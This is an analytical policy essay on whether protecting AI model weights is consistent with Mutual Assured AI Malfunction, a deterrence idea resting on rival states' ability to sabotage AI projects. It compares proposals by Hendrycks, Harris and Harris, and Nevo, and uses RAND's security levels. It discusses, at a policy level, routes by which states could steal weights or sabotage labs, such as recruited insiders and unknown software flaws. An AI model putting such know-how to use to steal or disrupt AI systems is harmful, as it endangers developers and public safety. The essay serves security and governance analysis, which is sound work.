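# Securing AI model weights while relying on rivals' ability to sabotage AI projects: are the two recommendations consistent?

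## What weight security and sabotage deterrence each require

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced a proposed deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and also recommended close protection of model weights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and securing them means stopping outsiders and insiders from copying or altering them. Under MAIM, states expect their rivals to sabotage any AI project that makes a bid for dominance. The two recommendations seem to conflict, because protecting weights requires laboratories that are hard to break into, while MAIM relies on rivals being able to disrupt the work inside them.

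### Model weights and why theft is permanent

A model's weights are an enormous set of numbers, stored in a file, that software gradually adjusts during training until the model performs well on a huge body of data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of the largest such files in the terabytes and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model from scratch would require the chips, data and research know-how that went into it.

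A thief needs far less, since RAND lists only two prerequisites for using stolen weights. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights.

A stolen copy of a model's weights has the same abilities as the original when run on suitable chips. The copy is more useful to someone with bad intentions, because a developer that sells access to its model can refuse some requests and watch for abuse, but cannot do this for a copy on someone else's machines. The developer also still has its own file after the theft, so nothing may appear to be missing.

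Weight security has to work in advance, because nobody can recall the weights if the thief publishes them. Other people download the file, pass it on and store it in places that no court or company can search, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. RAND cited press reports of leaks involving a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024, and judged that at least one of these leaks had put a leading model of the day permanently beyond its owner's control.

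### Copying, corrupting and stopping

Computer security specialists distinguish three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality fails when someone copies what the owner meant to keep secret. Integrity fails when someone alters a system or its data so that it no longer works as its makers intend. Availability fails when someone stops the system from running, whether through its software, its electricity supply or the building around it. RAND's report covers the theft of weights and treats protecting integrity and availability as separate tasks outside its scope.

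Different attackers want different things. A terrorist group seeking help with a biological weapon wants a working copy of a capable model and gains little by shutting down the laboratory that made it. A state that fears a rival's AI project wants the project to fail. It may also want a copy of the model, but it doesn't need one to sabotage the project.

Some protective measures affect only one of the three harms. RAND describes interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to read out the whole file of weights. Such an interface makes theft harder but doesn't protect the power supply. Staff vetting and isolated networks make it harder both to copy the weights and to corrupt them. Weight security covers altering as well as copying, so it overlaps with protection against some kinds of sabotage but has little to do with others.

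### The reasoning of MAIM

The argument for MAIM starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives a short version, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give a longer one in answer to critics. It runs as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overpower its rivals, perhaps even by undoing their nuclear deterrents.
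2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger every other state, including its allies.
3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project whichever way they expect it to turn out, and they cannot rest their survival on a promise of peaceful use.
4. Rivals also have the means. Frontier AI depends on very large data centres, which are difficult to put underground, and on fragile supply chains for chips. Hendrycks and Khoja added, as of September 2025, that security at most laboratories was lax.
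5. Each state, foreseeing a maiming attack (an attack meant to disable or set back its AI project), holds back from the bid for dominance.

MAIM is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The first two steps depend heavily on this recursion. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubted that one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state whose AI research had become fully automatic might leap ahead from a small lead, and might just as easily lose control in the process. Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt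 it.

Deterrence is one part of a three-part strategy. The second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to terrorist groups and other non-state actors. It includes securing model weights, tracking advanced chips, and technical safeguards against misuse. The third part, competitiveness, covers areas such as domestic chip manufacturing and the military use of AI. The strategy therefore relies on sabotage to deter rivals and recommends weight security to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors.

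### Denial and punishment

*Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2025), a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, describes deterrence as convincing an adversary not to take an unwanted action. The adversary has to believe that the deterring state is able and willing to carry out its threat. It also has to believe that the state will leave it alone if it refrains, since otherwise it has no reason to comply.

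Deterrence by denial persuades an adversary that its attempt will fail, as when strong defences discourage an invasion. Deterrence by punishment persuades it that the consequences, such as sanctions or retaliatory air strikes, will outweigh the gains even if the attempt succeeds. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces the distinction to Glenn Snyder's 1961 work.

Nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction, from which MAIM takes its name, deters only by threatening punishment. Each side can still destroy the other's cities after a surprise attack. Neither can prevent such an attack, and the threat of retaliation does not depend on preventing it.

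MAIM has a different structure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, classes it as denial. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a denial threat works by making a state expect failure, and under MAIM the state mainly stands to lose the AI project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe MAIM as preemption, in which rivals disrupt a project because they judge it an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack to avenge. The prospect of disruption can therefore deter even if nobody could tell who was behind it. But the last possible response listed in *Superintelligence Strategy* is broader hostilities that threaten assets unconnected with AI, and MIRI notes that this crosses into punishment.

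Under a threat of punishment, a state can secure its weapons laboratories as tightly as it likes without weakening deterrence, because its rival is aiming at something else, such as its cities. Defending the cities, however, could undermine the threat. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences that might have undermined the threat, as an example of efforts to keep nuclear deterrence stable. Under denial, the project that a state wants to protect is the same project that its rival must be able to wreck, so protection that defeats a maiming attack weakens the deterrent.

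Another objection to denial, from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, is that a state that halts its own programme loses essentially as much as one that suffers a maiming attack, since both lose the programme, so it might as well try its luck. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that tried its luck would still have to spend heavily on hardening its project against sabotage, and that threats tied to the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones. The reply seems right, because a state can forgo an intelligence recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry, and so gives up less by complying than the objection assumes. But the reply is weaker if sabotage only causes delay. MIRI expects interference with training to do little more than that, because developers can restart a run or return to an earlier saved version. MAIM works only if rivals can do serious and repeated damage,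 or at least if each government believes that they can.

### The apparent contradiction

Rivals cannot covertly disable a laboratory they cannot enter, so completely successful weight security would rule out the covert forms of sabotage that MAIM relies on. If covert sabotage is still possible, then someone can get inside the laboratory and may be able to steal the weights.

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, argue that a regime based on the threat of sabotage largely requires security that is strong enough to keep AI from spreading to non-state actors but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's progress. They leave open whether real projects will have such security. Hendrycks and Khoja, on the other side of the debate, openly accept the need for this weakness. They want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other" and advise states against hardening that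 others could see as a drastic escalation.

The two recommendations contradict each other, however, only if stealing weights and sabotaging a project require the same access, the same intruders have or lack that access, and this stays true over time. Whether they conflict therefore depends on which attacker and asset are involved, and when.

RAND grades defences on a five-step scale according to the attacker they can withstand. A laboratory could in principle be secure against criminals and terrorists but still open to a superpower's intelligence service. As long as that difference holds, a strategy can consistently require protection against terrorists and other non-state actors while relying on sabotage by superpowers. If it requires laboratories to keep superpowers out too, it can no longer rely on covert access for deterrence.

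The second question arises because an AI project has more to protect than its weights. It also has a training run in progress, computers, a power supply, a stock of chips and what Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The value of these insights shows in language models, where efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Insights are harder to contain than weights because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and a researcher can give one away in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an organisation might reasonably protect its weights to a higher standard than its insights. Because the level of security can differ between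 assets, a strategy could call for very tight control of the weights while leaving the data centre exposed to disruption from outside.

It is less certain how far the two requirements differ in practice. An intruder with full control of the computers that hold the weights could probably both copy the weights and tamper with them, whereas a missile strike requires no access to the computers. The simple claim that the two recommendations contradict each other therefore applies to covert sabotage from within, not to open attack.

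Rivals can disrupt a project's training run before there are finished weights to steal. Once training ends, theft becomes the larger worry, and disabling one data centre no longer removes the system if its owner keeps copies elsewhere.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to *Superintelligence Strategy* but doubtful of it, argues that security at state-backed AI projects will plausibly improve a good deal over a longer period, perhaps with large numbers of AI systems finding and repairing software flaws. If such projects came to resist both cyberattack and other covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. A government might then fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a decisive system there, at the risk of nuclear escalation. Even imperfect defences could be dangerous, because if some states lost the ability to sabotage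 while others kept it, those that had lost it might see few other ways to protect themselves.

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a temporary measure, which they hope will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify. Even if the strategy's two recommendations were consistent at the level of security laboratories had in 2025, they may stop being consistent once laboratories have followed its advice on protecting weights.

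## Establish what each strategy document recommends, and against whom

To check whether a strategy's advice on security conflicts with its reliance on sabotage, a reader needs to know which asset each recommendation concerns, which attacker it involves, and whose project is at stake. The advice "protect the weights" is incomplete because it doesn't name the attacker, which could be a terrorist group or Chinese intelligence. "AI projects should remain open to sabotage" could refer to Chinese projects, American ones or both.

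Two recommendations directly contradict each other only when they match on all three points. For example, a government that wants to keep Chinese hackers out of American laboratories cannot also rely on those hackers to restrain an American bid for dominance.

The proposals compared here come from researchers, technology executives and a private firm, and none of them is government policy.

### The limit in *Superintelligence Strategy*

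*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts adversaries into two classes. Superpowers respond to threats, so deterrence can restrain their intent. Rogue actors (terrorist groups and small pariah states) are less predictable, so the aim is to limit their capabilities. The executive summary calls on states to keep the weights of the most advanced systems out of rogue actors' hands, and does not mention rival superpowers there.

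In Section 5.2, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose defences strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who might leak weights out of ideological conviction. They advise against trying to stop the most capable states, and the section's heading describes superpower-proof information security as implausible.

Most of their reasons concern the drawbacks of such strict security. Blocking every route a leading intelligence service could use could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their expertise abroad, and the company would have to move everyone else to an isolated site. The authors expect such measures to fail, damage American competitiveness and raise the risk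 of escalation under MAIM.

Apart from escalation, the reasons to stop short of superpower-proof security are practical burdens that could shrink, for instance if vetting becomes faster or AI systems take over the repair of software flaws. Escalation would then be the only remaining reason, but Hendrycks and colleagues give it only half a sentence in Section 5.2. They say more in the chapter on deterrence, where they recall that the superpowers limited their missile defences in 1972 and recommend similar understandings against fortifying large data centres, because even rumours of such work could alarm a rival. That passage is about protecting buildings, however, and they never explain how far the same reasoning applies to protecting weights.

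Hendrycks defended the limit in an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He explained how easily a state could spy on laboratories through ordinary workplace software. When his host joked that somebody should tell the software's maker to improve its security, Hendrycks replied that he was not asking companies to become "state proof". He thought the attempt would take many years and make relations between states less stable. He preferred the model of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other inspect their territory from the air.

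*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out low, medium and high degrees of control over AI in a table and recommends the medium option in every row. For information security, the medium option is protection against well-financed terrorist groups. The high option is protection against the top-priority programmes of the most capable states, which is close to RAND's definition of SL5, its highest security level. The other high options include a pause on AI, nationalisation and a single state's monopoly on power.

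The authors also accept that a rival superpower may steal the weights, the main drawback of stopping at the medium level. They call such theft concerning but think public release may be far worse, because published weights also reach terrorists. They would rather superpowers competed in chip production and drone manufacturing than tried to be the only state with capable AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore does not plainly contradict itself, because it recommends keeping out one class of attacker and relies on a different class having access.

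It also assumes that each side's AI projects are vulnerable to attack. It recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack on them would spare civilians. A government would have little reason to follow this advice unless it accepted that its own data centres might be targets. MIRI similarly reads the overall proposal as limiting AI development at home as well as coercing rivals.

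Some details fit less well with the section's aim of keeping weights from rogue actors. In one example, a researcher at an American company visits an adversarial country, where officials demand confidential research ideas before letting the researcher leave. The attacker there is a government, and the asset is ideas rather than weights. Many of the suggested measures, such as multi-factor authentication and restricting access to staff who need it, would hinder any intruder, including a superpower, though a superpower could probably still get past them.

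The measures of progress proposed in the appendix create a more serious difficulty. Deterrence is measured by the number of critical zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) that could seriously damage a major AI project. A defensive programme that finds and repairs such flaws lowers this number, even if its only purpose is to stop terrorists. Because laboratories in different countries use some of the same software, a repair made for an American laboratory may also close a way into a Chinese one. The nonproliferation measures include untracked chips and the number of attempts needed to get past a model's safeguards, but none covers the security of weights. A government using these measures would therefore record the repair of a serious flaw as a loss of deterrence, without recording the protection gained.

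### Lax security as a premise

Six months after the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that deterrence can work partly because the laboratories' security is lax, and added that laboratories would lose a great deal of time and competitiveness if they closed the gaps soon. Their essay is about deterrence between states. It does not discuss terrorists or repeat the paper's call for a medium level of security, so someone who read only the essay might conclude that laboratories should keep their security lax.

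The argument requires only that a superpower can get into laboratories, not that their security is lax. A laboratory that followed the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* would no longer be lax, but a leading intelligence service might still get in. Whether any real laboratory could maintain that intermediate level of security is a separate question. A new strategy that borrows this premise should state it in the narrower form, because otherwise the first serious improvement in security will seem to refute it.

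Hendrycks and Khoja advise only against hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. This leaves room for ordinary improvements, but they don't say where the line falls. They describe a case well beyond it, in which a state hardens its project while dismissing demands for transparency and ignoring earlier, milder sabotage. Rivals could then take the hardening as proof of hostile intent and consider stronger action.

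In their account, hardening thus makes sabotage more difficult, and rivals also draw conclusions from it about the state that does it. This creates a problem for weight security, because rivals may be unable to tell whether a state is moving staff to an isolated site to guard against theft or to begin a bid for dominance. A strategy that recommends strong protection for weights would need some way to show rivals what the protection is for.

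A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* goes further than the essay. The commenter argues that states should work to preserve mutual vulnerability even as changes in AI development erode it. These changes include hardened infrastructure, a move away from large central data centres, and heavy security that makes projects harder to watch or steal weights from. A state could enforce some of the conditions for mutual vulnerability alone, for example by threatening to maim a project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Other conditions would need both sides to agree.

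In this version, weight security strong enough to keep out a superpower endangers deterrence, whatever the security is meant for. States would have to compensate for that security or forgo it.

### MAIM as a description and as a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a claim about how states will behave or how they should. The comment beneath their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer. The descriptive claim is that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and that the threat of it will restrain states. The normative claim is that states should preserve both the vulnerability and the restraint.

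*Superintelligence Strategy* gives different accounts of whether MAIM already exists. According to the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the executive summary they are approaching such a position, in the introduction it could emerge, and in an appendix answer it may soon exist.

Separating vulnerability from deterrence makes these statements easier to reconcile. Data centres were already exposed to missiles and laboratories to spies when the paper came out. Deterrence also requires governments to recognise this exposure and expect their rivals to exploit it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a stable standoff requires only this shared recognition. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not what China was thinking at the time.

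Recognition of MAIM as a deterrent was still limited in February 2026. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and experts for *AI and International Security* (2026). They found no consensus in the national security community on what international security would mainly require in a world with powerful AI, and no interviewee was confident of knowing the best course of action. These findings don't establish what leaders in Beijing believe, but they count against treating MAIM as a deterrent that both sides already understand.

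Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, turns the descriptive claim into a forecast. He takes the case of an American lead and breaks the argument into three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this a probability of about 70%.
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
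3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60% as well.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney calls the premises largely independent, but the calculation doesn't require this, because each later probability already assumes that the earlier premises hold. One reader replied with figures that give about 60% when milder forms of sabotage count, and much less for extreme attacks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how severe an attack China would be willing to make.

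Delaney's normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to improve their AI slowly and together, each under threat of sabotage by the other. This conclusion could hold even if the descriptive claim is unlikely to be true. If the standoff is desirable but unlikely to arise unaided, its supporters need to do more to bring it about. Someone could also expect the standoff but dislike it and want to escape it.

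Strong weight security contradicts MAIM only if MAIM is a recommendation as well as a description. A government can consistently believe that China is able to sabotage American laboratories and try to end that ability, although success would make the description no longer true. It cannot consistently try to end an ability that it wants to preserve. *Superintelligence Strategy* both describes why MAIM is the default and explains how to maintain it, so it cannot avoid the conflict by claiming only to describe the world. It avoids the conflict by limiting how much security it recommends.

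Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative to preserving MAIM. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack, harden its projects and conceal their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear understandings between the two sides. It would also keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which MAIM is meant to prevent.

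### Mutual vulnerability and one-sided advantage

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published by the firm Gladstone AI, openly seeks such a lead. It recommends that the United States secure its own AI development against China while disrupting China's. Harris and Harris spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and people who had run hacking campaigns for states. They concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

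Several of the security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed expected roughly this sequence if nothing changes: an American laboratory comes close to superintelligence, and China notices, copies what it needs, sabotages the laboratory deniably, and hands the stolen work to Chinese companies to finish. The same state would both steal and sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* stays consistent by separating rogue actors who steal from superpowers who sabotage. That distinction fails in this scenario because the attacker Harris and Harris most want to keep out is a superpower.

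They want the United States to actively delay China's progress, secure American research against theft, and only then push on towards superintelligence, since advances in an insecure laboratory would help China at least as much as the United States. They also want any national project to include offensive operations from the first day. The specialists they consulted thought that no defence could be perfect and that a project could be safe only if its defenders also went after its attackers.

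This plan also passes the three-point test, but for a different reason. The defended project is American and the sabotaged project is Chinese, so no two recommendations match on all three points. At least for sabotage from within, the plan needs Chinese security to fail where American security succeeds, which is a one-sided advantage. Under mutual vulnerability, by contrast, each government accepts that the other can disrupt its project.

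Two states can follow *Superintelligence Strategy* at the same time, since each would keep out terrorists and remain exposed to the other. The Gladstone plan cannot succeed for both, because if both secured their laboratories, neither could sabotage the other from within. If both failed, each would remain exposed, and the result would resemble MAIM without either having chosen it. Harris and Harris expect the superpowers to sabotage and disrupt each other's projects, and a footnote citing Hendrycks adds that this could produce a new and potentially unstable equilibrium. So they largely accept MAIM as a description of what may happen, but they reject it as a goal.

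It is far from clear that the advantage would lie only with America. Harris and Harris report that some data-centre components have no supplier outside China, and that teams studying existing data centres have so far concluded that these cannot be made secure enough. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek required certain employees to hand in their passports, and that would-be investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee. They cite this as evidence that China has made superintelligence a national priority, but it is also evidence that China is tightening its own security. Much of the discussion of how to delay China is redacted in the published version, so any evidence that Chinese projects would remain vulnerable to American operations may be in the redacted passages.

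Part of the plan does not depend on Chinese laboratories being insecure. Harris and Harris say that slowing China's AI is already a core part of American strategy, and they cite DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that export controls on AI hardware are the main limit on Chinese progress. Restricting chip sales works however well the buyer guards its networks. Covert operations inside Chinese projects, however, require Chinese security to fail while American security holds.

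Harris and Harris also argue against the mutual alternative. None of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Harris and Harris cite Russia's violations of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and China's reluctance to discuss its nuclear build-up, and judge that the technology to enforce an agreement without trust is years away. This objection is strong against versions of MAIM that include inspections and formal limits on hardening, but weaker against the basic version, which, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, requires no new treaty. Harris and Harris also respond to the worry that sabotaging China would be provocative, arguing that building superintelligence is provocative enough already, with or without a national project.

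They think a state in a race cannot guard its weights closely while leaving its data centres exposed to attack. If an adversary destroys a highly secure data centre, its owner must either stop and fall behind, or move the work to a less secure site where the adversary can steal the weights. They add that some attacks costing about $20,000 could disable multi-billion-dollar infrastructure for six months, although the remedy would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

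A footnote makes an exception, credited to Hendrycks. If the United States and China were only trying to stop each other from reaching superintelligence, the owner of a wrecked data centre would not need to hurry to another site. It might lose the use of its best model for a while, but could keep a copy of the weights safe fairly easily.

The exception helps MAIM only once MAIM is working. If states have stopped racing, they can protect weights tightly and leave data centres vulnerable. If they are still racing, an attack on a data centre may lead a state to move its weights somewhere less secure, and the two recommendations interfere with each other when a government would most want both. A strategy that treats weights and data centres differently should therefore include a plan for where the weights go after an attack.

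### Security as an option

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes that the United States develop the means to protect AI systems even from the most capable states. Nevo was also the first author of RAND's earlier report on weight security, but the newer proposal covers malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. It lists threats ranging from stolen passwords and bribed staff to armed break-ins and military takeover, though it does not discuss missile strikes.

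If the United States put all of this into practice, a rival superpower would have very little covert access left. Nevo's proposal doesn't depend on that access, so it is internally consistent. It would have the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important American systems in quarterly exercises to find weaknesses, but it doesn't call for sabotaging foreign projects. A conflict arises only if a government combines the proposal with a strategy that relies on mutual vulnerability.

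Even then, the conflict might not arise immediately. Nevo recommends developing the tools over two or three years, without necessarily deploying them all, so that the government could raise security quickly if AI systems became strategically important. The first facilities would be small pilots that run finished models but do not carry out the main stage of training. They could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out, after training, to need strong protection. During that period, some finished weights might be very secure while training runs elsewhere remained open to disruption, which could be compatible with MAIM. Full-scale secure data centres, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars, would be much harder to reconcile with it.

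An unused option could still alarm a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state pursuing a decisive weapon may tempt others to act while they still can, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a facility that would end a rival's covert access. Delaney therefore lists forgoing SL5 among the policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. Nevo would presumably reply that the tools take years to develop, so a government that waits until it needs them will get them too late.

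Nevo and Hendrycks disagree more about how far security should eventually go than about what laboratories needed when they wrote. Nevo reports that for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, which does not cover cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Hendrycks and his co-authors want protection against ideological insiders, so DeepMind's plan fell short by their standard as well. A government could follow both proposals at first and would have to choose between them only later.

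### The four proposals compared

The table gives the three-point reading of each proposal. Its last column shows the security failure the proposal depends on and whether the authors acknowledge it.

| Document | Who is to be kept out | Who can still sabotage whom | Failure of security it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue actors and ideological insiders | Each superpower can sabotage the other's projects | Openly: laboratories and data centres stay vulnerable to superpowers |
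| *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja | Nobody in particular; the essay warns against drastic hardening | Each superpower can sabotage the other's projects | Openly: most laboratories have lax security. Silently: superpowers could still get in after moderate improvements |
| *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris | China above all, and other adversary states | The United States can sabotage Chinese projects, but China can no longer sabotage American ones | Silently: Chinese projects stay open to American operations after American projects have closed to Chinese ones |
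| *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo | Most attackers at first, and the most capable states if the government uses the option | Rivals keep some access to American projects until the United States deploys full protection | None, because the proposal does not rely on sabotage |

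## Choose a security level that stops criminals but not a superpower

The security limit in *Superintelligence Strategy* works only if some level of protection stops terrorists and ideological insiders but not superpowers. A laboratory must also be able to reach that level without exceeding it, and the level must still stop those groups but not superpowers as attackers and defenders get better tools.

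### RAND's levels and attacker categories

In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched a security level to each. The staff and budget figures for each category are for a single operation, so an organisation that can afford many operations may be much richer than its category suggests.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Staff and time | Budget |
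|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists, such as individual hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
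| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Besides more money and staff, OC4 and OC5 attackers have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC5 attackers also have expertise years ahead of anything public and access they have built up over decades. Insiders belong to OC3 because they already have access to sensitive systems, even though a senior researcher who turns against the laboratory has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate.

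To build the scale, RAND listed 38 methods of stealing weights and asked experts how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each. A protective measure first appears at the lowest level where attackers have more than about a 20% chance of using the method it blocks. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below.

SL2 is mostly good industry practice, applied everywhere. At SL3, a laboratory cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through restricted software and runs a programme to detect insider threats. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces another. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. SL4 also relies on hardware for the most important controls, because RAND does not trust software alone against states. At SL5, the laboratory keeps its weights on a completely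 isolated network except when it needs them to serve users.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A year later, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the top-priority operations of highly capable states.

### What each level leaves open to a superpower

The target that Hendrycks and colleagues set matches SL3 almost exactly, since well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees are both OC3 attackers.

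SL3 is not meant to stop OC4 operations, and the most capable states can run more than a hundred of them a year. A rival could therefore target several laboratories, try again after a failure, and start with mild interference before doing anything drastic. This suits MAIM, because Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to have a range of responses that escalate from espionage to open hostilities.

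SL4 would stop most of those routine operations. The rival would have to mount a top-priority operation, which could cost up to $1 billion and take years. A bid for superintelligence would presumably justify the expense, so SL4 does not rule out covert sabotage. The time is a bigger problem, because if an intelligence recursion took only months, the rival would have to start its operation well before it knew that anyone was making a bid for dominance. Deterrence at SL4 therefore depends on intelligence services gaining access in advance and keeping it.

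SL5 would also stop most top-priority operations. Some might still succeed, but a government could hardly count on that, so its threat to sabotage a rival's AI project would rest mainly on physical attack.

SL3 therefore fits the strategy comfortably, SL4 might, and SL5 does not. These judgements are approximate, partly because RAND's levels measure protection against theft, and a laboratory may be easier or harder to sabotage than to steal from.

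They are also approximate because experts disagree most about the strongest attackers. The specialists RAND consulted largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do and what measures SL1 and SL2 required, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, in which case a laboratory that follows the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* has already shut out the superpowers. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, even SL5 would leave MAIM intact.

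A laboratory that knows of no break-ins cannot easily tell whether its security keeps superpowers out or whether one has already thoroughly penetrated it. Most of the skilled, persistent intruders that RAND discusses remain inside a system for years before anyone finds them, and national security experts told RAND's researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of top-level state attacks.

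### What only a state can do

RAND identified eight methods of theft that are probably beyond attackers up to OC3 but within reach of states. Many depend more on people and physical presence than on hacking skill. They include getting an agent hired, gaining leverage over the whole organisation, and getting past a building's entry controls.

States are more likely to succeed with most other methods. For example, RAND estimates that OC3 attackers have a 20–40% chance of successfully using ready access to large numbers of unknown software flaws, compared with 60–80% for OC4 attackers and more than 80% for OC5 attackers. These figures compare attackers against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Their chances would be lower against a well-defended AI laboratory.

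The space between "too weak" and "too strong" therefore consists of a few attack methods that only states can use, plus the advantage states get from spending more on the others. A laboratory could not create this space by neglecting one area of an otherwise strong defense, because a terrorist group could exploit that area too. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not compensate for weakness against another. The laboratory would need SL3 protection throughout and could leave only openings that terrorists could not exploit.

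### North Korea and other attackers in between

Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states as rogue actors, but their target for information security mentions only terrorists and ideological insiders. This omission matters because North Korea, which they would presumably class as a pariah state, is much more capable than a terrorist group.

RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10–20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. That is 40 to 80 times the maximum budget of an OC4 operation. The evidence is weak, since it comes from a defector's account in a 2015 news report, but even a tenth of the sum would pay for several such operations. North Korea probably lacks the decades of accumulated access that define OC5. It seems to belong in OC4, so SL3 would not reliably keep it out.

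A strategy could respond in one of three ways, each with a cost:

- It could stop at SL3 and accept that North Korea may steal the weights. Controls on chips would limit how widely North Korea could use them, but running a model takes far less computing power than training one.
- It could raise the standard to SL4. This would also stop most routine operations by China or the United States, and leave MAIM dependent on a few very expensive ones.
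- It could treat North Korea as a state that threats can restrain. Hendrycks and his co-authors would then have to explain why it is an exception among rogue actors.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not choose among these. Anyone drafting a similar strategy should decide whether the security must stop North Korea before choosing a level, because stopping it may require SL4 rather than SL3.

Attackers can also trade with one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the chips or engineers to exploit a stolen research insight might sell it to someone who has them. A criminal group could therefore supply a state, and a state that wanted deniability could encourage this. The categories describe how capable an operation is, so they are little help in predicting who will end up with what it steals.

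### Insider programmes

Some defences work against everyone. A security team would see much the same behaviour from an employee who wants to publish the weights out of conviction as from one whom a foreign service has bribed or threatened, because both have legitimate access and a plausible reason to use it.

The SL3 measures against insiders apply whatever the insider's motive. Several people must approve sensitive access, automated systems look for unusual activity, and few staff can reach the weights. RAND notes that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. These measures are awkward for MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues name recruited and extorted insiders as one of the main means of covert sabotage. The programme they recommend against ideologues would catch some of these insiders too.

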